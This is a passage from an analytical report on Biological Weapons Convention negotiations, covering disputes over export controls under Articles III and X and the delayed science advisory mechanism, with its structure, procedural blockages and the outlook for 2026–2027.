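The United States then offered to accept Article X in (b) if members added a different sub-paragraph (c), encouraging them to provide assistance under Article X to support all articles of the treaty, "including inter alia Article three". This was milder than its proposal of the day before because it concerned assistance and no longer praised transfer controls. It might have directed some assistance to countries that wanted to write or enforce export laws.

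France supported the offer. Cuba refused it, warning of a "Pandora's box" of references to articles, though its own insistence on Article X had helped to prompt such references. China objected that Article X has no direct relation with Article III. This objection is hard to reconcile with the closing words of Article X, which tie the exchange to the rest of the treaty. The October 2025 draft had also listed help with Article III among the objectives of the cooperation programme. Iran said that it could not accept the offer yet and needed more time.

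Iran then proposed a sub-paragraph, taken from the 2011 declaration, encouraging members not to use Article III to restrict transfers for purposes consistent with the treaty. Iran left out the declaration's accompanying sentence on effective national export controls. Its proposal also joined Articles III and X in one sentence, minutes after China had called a direct link between them inappropriate. The text would have done little to resolve the usual dispute, which is over whether a transfer's purpose is peaceful.

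Iran also turned down a South African suggestion to accept the undisputed words of (b) and leave the rest for later. Earlier in the meeting it had held back a paragraph calling for regular discussions of obstacles to cooperation, which it presumably wants, because it preferred to treat the texts as a package. Exporting states had done much the same the day before, when India explained that delegations do not want to be seen giving way on one text before they know what they will get in others.

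On 21 August, India mentioned that negotiators were discussing whether to move the first American proposal, on the importance of transfer controls, to the section of Annex I on national implementation. The case for export controls could then appear there, and Article X in the section on cooperation. This looks more promising than another exchange of sub-paragraphs, since it would meet Cuba's objection that such material does not belong under cooperation and still keep the sentence exporters want. Negotiators could also quote the two 2011 sentences together, as the October 2025 preamble did.

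On 27 August the secretariat circulated Rev.7, the draft with all the August edits. The facilitators planned to keep consulting before the December session. Sub-paragraph (b), the paragraph on the Advisory Group's discussions and the choice between "may", "should" and "will" were still open in August. Negotiators must now settle these points, along with the fund, the donors' seats and the role of consensus in the mechanism.

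## The science mechanism: what the dispute delayed and what it did not

Hardly any delegation opposes the science mechanism, the Working Group's proposed advisory body on biology. Yet it still does not exist, four years after the 2022 Review Conference decided to develop it. This is partly because delegations will not set it up without the cooperation mechanism, where the argument over export denials continues, and partly for reasons that have little to do with exports.

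### How it would work

Members now review new science together mainly at Review Conferences. The International Science Council (2025), a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, says they have otherwise relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional submissions from national delegations.

Negotiators started with two models. One was a small panel of selected experts, like the Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which can take up a new question quickly. The other was a body open to experts from every member state. The current draft combines them. All member states could take part in the Review Group, which would meet in Geneva four days a year. The Review Conference would appoint up to 25 of the group's experts to a Reporting Committee, where they would serve as individuals, not government representatives. In February 2026, members agreed to pay for the committee's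 experts from compulsory dues, so an expert from a poor country would not need a sponsor.

Temporary working groups of about 15 experts would study particular questions. If a laboratory published a new way of making a toxin, for instance, a group could examine whether the method made weapons easier to produce. Each year, the Reporting Committee would write a report and the Review Group would report to the members. The Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. All of this would be advice that governments could ignore.

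The chair, Ambassador Meyer, gave a recent reason for wanting such advice when he opened the August 2026 session. Researchers had reportedly used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. In remarks quoted by CBW Events, he saw medical promise in such advances but feared they could outpace members' "collective ability to understand their governance and prevent their misuse". A Review Conference that meets in 2027 and again in 2032 would struggle to keep up with a field moving that fast.

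The mechanism could also help in the export dispute. In December 2025 Cuba suggested that the mechanism review any pathogen lists members discuss as part of verification. An opinion from a body open to everyone would give buyers and exporters a common assessment to argue from, though it would not bind the Australia Group, which writes its own pathogen list.

When members discussed the science mechanism in August 2025, delegations concerned with security stressed early warning of threats, and those concerned with development stressed the benefits for cooperation. According to CBW Events, neither side criticised the other's priorities.

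### Why it has to wait for the cooperation mechanism

The 2022 Review Conference paired the two mechanisms. Delegations discussed science advice in some detail, but cut more and more of that detail in the final week as they looked for consensus. CBW Events (2022) had pointed out beforehand that every issue at a Review Conference is linked to others.

The two mechanisms remained linked after the conference. CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024) judged that neither was likely to pass without the other. The link held back the science mechanism more, because its design was further along. In December 2024 the plenary discussion of it took little more than an hour, while basic features of the cooperation mechanism were still in dispute.

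Iran defended the link openly. On 9 December 2024 it repeated that the cooperation mechanism should deal with sanctions and export denials. The next day, in the debate on the science mechanism, it told delegates that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The link makes sense as a bargaining position because Western governments want science advice for security reasons, and if they got it first, Iran would have less to offer in return for a concession on export denials.

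### The attempt to start early

Several governments tried to move the two mechanisms forward together, separately from the rest of the package. In August 2024 the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, called for an "early harvest", in which a Special Conference in 2025 would set up both. Meyer later proposed giving the mechanisms provisional mandates, so that members could learn from them while working on verification. He circulated draft decisions in early December.

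Russia stopped the talks on the evening of 12 December. It based its objection on a sentence in the 2022 mandate, reproduced by the BWC Working Group, under which the group adopts its report "at the completion of its work". Russia read that sentence as applying to the two mechanisms, which would then have to wait until the group had finished all its other topics.

Russia has an argument, since the text provides for one report at the end. But Bencini, who had overseen the text's adoption, rejected this interpretation. Russia had also accepted the group's timetable, which set aside days for the mechanisms only in 2023 and 2024, so members had evidently expected to settle their main features early. An angry Meyer told the plenary the next day that the mechanisms would now "at best" be "born old". CBW Events notes that none of Russia's usual allies publicly endorsed its action.

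Thirty-nine states set out a contrary reading of the mandate in a joint paper. Most were European, and none were African or Latin American. A simple majority of the treaty's members, then 94 of 187, could have called a Special Conference anyway. But by custom the conference would have made decisions by consensus, and Russia could have objected again. By late 2025 the next Review Conference was so close that a Special Conference would have saved little time, and both mechanisms were back in the single draft report.

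The export dispute explains only part of this failure. Russia had echoed Iran's complaints about sanctions that week, but the objection that ended the talks was about procedure. Iran insisted on a complete package, so it might well have blocked the plan if Russia had not. Nobody can tell, because the talks ended before delegations had to decide.

Pairing the science mechanism with the cooperation mechanism caused further delay in December 2025. Delegates read through the draft report paragraph by paragraph, spent nearly all of the last day on the cooperation mechanism, and closed the session before they reached the science annex. They spent most of that day discussing the composition and duties of the Steering Group, not denials. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, had warned them that failure to agree that week would probably delay the measures until 2028 at the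 earliest.

### Quarrels with other causes

Russia has also used the science text as leverage over verification. On 18 August 2026 it repeatedly refused to turn yellow passages green, including one on the mechanism's leadership and another on replacement experts. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia demanded that members first turn a paragraph in another annex green. In the February draft, that paragraph concerned possible legally binding verification measures. The United States had raised questions about the term "legally binding" on 17 August. Meyer told Russia that it was the only delegation taking this approach.

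Delegations also disagree about consensus, which scientists usually take to mean broad agreement and diplomats take to mean that nobody objects. Some delegations wanted the experts' reports to be adopted by consensus, though many of them would accept a report that set out differing opinions. The rule would do little harm if reports could include those differences, but otherwise one expert could keep a warning out of a report. Russia has pressed hardest to write consensus into the mechanism, and Germany has insisted on keeping the words "by consensus" in brackets. On 21 August the two clashed over a paragraph that a small group led by Pakistan had just rewritten. Russia then asked to return to the older version, and the group's revision stayed out of the draft.

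Members also disagree about the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties. Some governments say only a Review Conference can take decisions, while others say it can delegate them. This came up when delegates discussed who should receive the experts' annual reports. The United States proposed sending them to the annual meeting, and the United Kingdom, France, Germany and South Korea were sympathetic. The British delegate argued that holding five annual reports until a Review Conference "seriously undermines the value" of the advice. Russia and Cuba opposed any role for the annual meeting, and Iran wanted the reports to pass through the Review Group to the Review Conference.

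The two sides here look much like those in the export dispute, but this disagreement is about how much members may do between Review Conferences, and it would exist even if nobody had ever refused an export. The annual meeting is also weak at present. It has held no substantive discussion since 2022 because Russia objects to observers' rights there.

A smaller dispute in February 2026 was also about control. Temporary working groups would normally give 60 days' notice of a meeting, and Russia and Cuba wanted member states to approve any shorter period. The United States, Germany, Canada, Australia, Pakistan, Norway and South Korea preferred to let the experts decide. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia argued that "in terms of science, nothing can change in the space of just a month". This argument is weak because the body is meant to keep up with fast-moving research. The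 members settled on leaving the decision to the experts.

Choosing the experts has proved awkward for more practical reasons. In 2025 Meyer suggested that the president of the Review Conference should select the committee. By February 2026 delegations were leaning towards a list that the mechanism's chair would compile from governments' nominations, for the Review Conference to adopt as a whole. But the first chair would have to start work before the mechanism existed. France asked what would happen if the conference could not agree on 25 names, since members might then wait five years for another chance. Delegations also disagreed about who should replace an expert who left. Some would have let the expert's government name a successor, but many preferred to leave the choice to the mechanism's chair, because a successor named by a government would look like its representative.

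The argument over balance on the committee divides countries differently. Niger asked for wording that would guarantee "equitable geographical representation", and Algeria, China, Iran, Panama, South Africa and Thailand supported a reference to geography. Cuba, Spain, South Africa and Panama were among those who wanted "gender balance", while Russia and Iran preferred to mention equal opportunities for men and women. Only the United States wanted none of this language. When a compromise appeared on 21 August, Spain objected that it diluted the reference to gender, and Panama, Uganda, Cuba and Togo also found it inadequate. Uganda's delegate said he would be shocked if experts met to discuss outbreaks like those in his country without people from the places affected. His objection resembles the complaint about the Australia Group, but here Spain and Cuba are on the same side and no other country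 sides with the United States.

Inexperience has probably added to the delay. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had helped diplomats learn how scientific advice works. CBW Events estimates that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still taking part.

### What members agreed in August 2026

The small group on science made steady progress that week. It settled the reporting dispute in a day. The Review Group would report annually to "states parties", without specifying at which meeting, and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. Members then agreed on how long temporary working groups could last, which topics the Review Group would discuss and how to compose the Reporting Committee. They would meet informally to fill a vacancy, avoiding the cost of a formal session.

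Governments agreed on only part of one paragraph on transfers. In the United Nations transcript of the session, India spoke of "deeply held views", and its compromise mostly reused language that governments had accepted before. The science negotiators had more room to draft something new because they could produce a workable reporting schedule without settling the status of the annual meeting. Any new sentence on transfers might be used to argue against a government's licensing laws.

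The science text is still unfinished. When the session closed, members had not agreed on the role of consensus, the wording on gender and geography, or part of the text on the mechanism's leadership. They had also struggled to decide what should happen if an expert failed to declare a conflict of interest. A deal on transfers would therefore not be enough to start the mechanism, although the package is unlikely to pass without such a deal.

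### The package before the December session

The draft as a whole has advanced quickly. Members had agreed on about half of it in December 2025. Green and yellow text made up roughly 75% by the end of the February session and 93.5% by late August. But Meyer warned in February that what remained might be the hardest part. He also wants the report to contain measures that the 2027 Review Conference can put into effect at once, because anything that needs a further process could be delayed until the next conference in 2032. Governments would also have to provide more money, because the first phase, including both mechanisms, would cost two to three times the treaty's current budget, according to estimates from 2025.

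Bencini was still optimistic in August, but he told delegates that if the process imploded, as he warned it could, they would be back at "square one". In the United Nations transcript, he dates that to 2021, before the Working Group existed. He did not expect governments to repeat four years of work.

Some individual delegates have begun to talk of strengthening controls on biological weapons in another forum, though no delegation has formally proposed it. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Science advice could support investigations of alleged use under the Protocol, and because the Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, nobody would have to balance two mechanisms. For the same reason, developing countries would lose much of their leverage over cooperation and exports. The move would also leave unsettled who appoints the experts and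 whether they must all agree.

The Working Group's tenth session has not yet begun. The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) schedules the session to end on Friday 11 December. The annual Meeting of States Parties follows on 14 December and is due to set the dates of the Review Conference.
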